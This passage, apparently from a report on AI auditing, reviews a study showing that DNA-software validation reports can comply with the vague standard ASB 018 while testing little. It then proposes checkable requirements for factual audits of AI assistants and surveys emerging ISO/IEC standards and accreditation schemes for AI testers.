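Many of these proposals rely on good standards. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined ASB 018, an existing standard for probabilistic genotyping software. American forensic laboratories use this software to judge whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample. Each laboratory has to test the software before using it on real cases, and courts may treat compliance with ASB 018 as a sign that the results are reliable.

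The researchers compared five test reports with every requirement in the standard. All five could count as compliant, yet they tested much less than the standard's own stated aims would suggest:

- An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample. In one New York audit, users underestimated this for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some false negatives followed. Two other laboratories gave the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case.
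- All five measured accuracy only on samples from one person, although the standard also treats simple two-person mixtures as suitable.
- One report called false-negative rates of up to 16% "as expected", without having defined an acceptable rate.
- None used the failures it found to rule out any type of sample.

Jin and colleagues blame the standard's vague wording. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors, and almost any test meets those requirements.

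The evidence is limited to five reports on one product, STRmix, which more than 90 American laboratories use. The researchers deliberately chose the most permissive reading of each requirement, and a strict assessor might have failed some of the reports. Only one report includes a claim of compliance with ASB 018, and three are older than the standard. The study shows that laboratories could have met the standard without changing anything, which is a problem if judges take compliance as reassurance, but it doesn't show that the standard made testing worse.

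AI audits could easily repeat this. Giving the software the true number of contributors is much like testing an assistant only on tidy, complete questions. A standard for factual audits should therefore demand things that an outsider can check:

| Vague requirement | Requirement an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Consider variation between runs | Ask at least 100 randomly chosen questions twice and publish the share of verdicts that differ |
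| Use representative questions | Name the group of users and publish how the auditor drew questions from theirs |
| Address grading errors | Publish the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each assistant, with 95% ranges |
| Discuss limitations | List the topics, languages and products to which the results don't apply |

Detailed rules may also lead auditors to do the minimum and stop thinking. Jin and colleagues recommend that people other than a standard's users help write it, such as defence lawyers when the standard covers DNA software. For AI audits, these people could include advice workers who see what happens when people act on a wrong answer.

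### Standards and accreditation for AI testing

No international standard for testing the factual reliability of assistants seems to be ready. The closest project is ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers assessing the quality of generative AI systems that take and produce text. Singapore put it forward in April 2026, and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says it will make test results easier to reproduce and compare. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the project's official entry, still lists it as under development, with a working group draft. The planned scope includes how to analyse, interpret and document results, so the standard could eventually cover much of what an audit protocol needs.

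A second proposal, ISO/IEC 26200 (*Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models*), would be less useful because its scope excludes proprietary language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Voting on whether to start work on it closed in December 2025.

Accreditation of testers is moving faster, but mostly for other purposes:

| Scheme | What it covers | What it leaves open |
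|---|---|---|
| Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme, due by the third quarter of 2026 | Firms that test generative AI applications for safety and reliability | Changes to a system after the test |
| CREST, August 2026 | Firms that test the security of AI systems | Whether answers are true |
| BSI's UK accreditation, November 2025 | Certifying how companies manage AI | Whether answers are true |
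| NVIDIA's Halos inspection laboratory, June 2026 | Safety of robots and other physical AI | Chatbots |

The Singapore scheme comes closest to what factual auditors need. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors will check a firm's track record and finances, and whether its testing services meet technical guidelines. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The published criteria don't mention proficiency testing, so a firm could apparently qualify without ever grading the same answers as its competitors. An auditor round would fit naturally into the scheme.

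Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, describes a similar gap in the security market, where buyers had no recognised way to judge a testing firm's expertise. BSI, the British standards body, also sells its own tests. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reported in October that one assesses language models' performance. The accreditation BSI (2025) announced is for certifying management systems, so it isn't evidence that BSI can measure an error rate accurately.

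Accreditation also doesn't guarantee that a laboratory is independent of vendors. The laboratory in ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) belongs to NVIDIA and inspects systems that other companies build with NVIDIA's technology. It may be competent, but a reader comparing vendors would also want to know who owns it.
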